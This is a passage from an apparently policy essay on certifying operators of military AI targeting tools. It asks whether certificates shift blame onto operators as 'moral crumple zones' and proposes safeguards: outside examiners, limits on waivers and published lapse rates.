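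### Whether a certificate shifts blame onto the operator

A certificate might also hurt the person who holds it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame even though their instruments were misleading.

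A certificate could make it easier for suppliers and commanders to shift blame to the operator. After a mistaken strike, a supplier could point out that the analyst had passed an exam on the tool's limits, and a commander could say that he had relied on a qualified person. Neither would have to explain why the software showed her an old label or why she had 30 seconds to check it.

The aftermath of the *McCain* collision gives the objection some support. In 2018 the captain and a chief petty officer whose duties included training sailors on the steering system pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also changed the design, but later, announcing in 2019 that it would replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones. The captain had authority over who stood watch, so it was reasonable to hold him partly responsible.

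Operators can also be blamed when they have no certificate. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 even though he had followed his training. A detailed certificate might have helped him, because it would have recorded that nobody had tested him on false tracks or on what happened when he readied the launchers. It can also show that a commander assigned an operator to work outside the conditions in which she passed her test.

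For this to protect the operator, the certificate must list what the test left out, and the tool's logs must record what she saw and how long she had. She also needs the right to refuse work her certificate does not cover. Investigators should then ask whether another certified operator, with the same screen and the same time, would probably have made the same mistake. They could test this by replaying the case to several certified operators. If most approve the strike, the fault lies mainly in the tool, the procedure or the examination.

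Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military as a whole had a duty to take all feasible precautions at Minab and clearly failed to do so. That duty would remain even if every operator involved had held a valid certificate.

### Keeping the standard during a war

Outside examiners are the most obvious safeguard against a short-staffed commander passing weak candidates. After the 2017 collisions, the Navy set up a separate group in Japan to oversee the training and certification of ships there, so the people who needed a ship at sea no longer decided alone whether its crew was ready. For AI tools, an examiner from another command could choose the test cases and mark the results. She would need direct access to the current software to avoid testing people on an old version.

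No military will accept a rule without exceptions, so the limits on waivers matter more than a ban. The Navy let ships with expired certificates sail if someone had approved a plan to reduce the risk, and after the collisions it cancelled those plans for ships based in Japan. A stricter rule for targeting might let an uncertified analyst work for 14 days if a certified colleague checks each of her decisions. A senior officer outside her chain of command would have to sign any renewal. Congress would have to write these limits into law to stop the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board from waiving them.

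The third safeguard is to publish how many certificates have lapsed. If five of a unit's 50 analysts have expired certificates, the lapse rate is 10 per cent, but those five might work the night shift and handle 30 per cent of the targets. The share of targets handled by analysts with expired certificates is a better measure of the risk than the share of analysts, and a military could calculate it from the tool's logs. An enemy might use the published figures to find weak units, so the military could publish totals after a delay and give Congress the details in secret.

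Publishing the rate of expired certifications will not be enough by itself. GAO warned about the Japan-based ships in 2015, and their rate rose more than fivefold afterwards. Commanders criticized for a high rate can also lower it by making the test easier. Outside examiners would make that harder. A law could also require a unit to stop using the tool for new strikes once its rate passed a set level. In a war like the one against Iran, the commander would then have to choose between fewer strikes and an openly recorded breach of the law.
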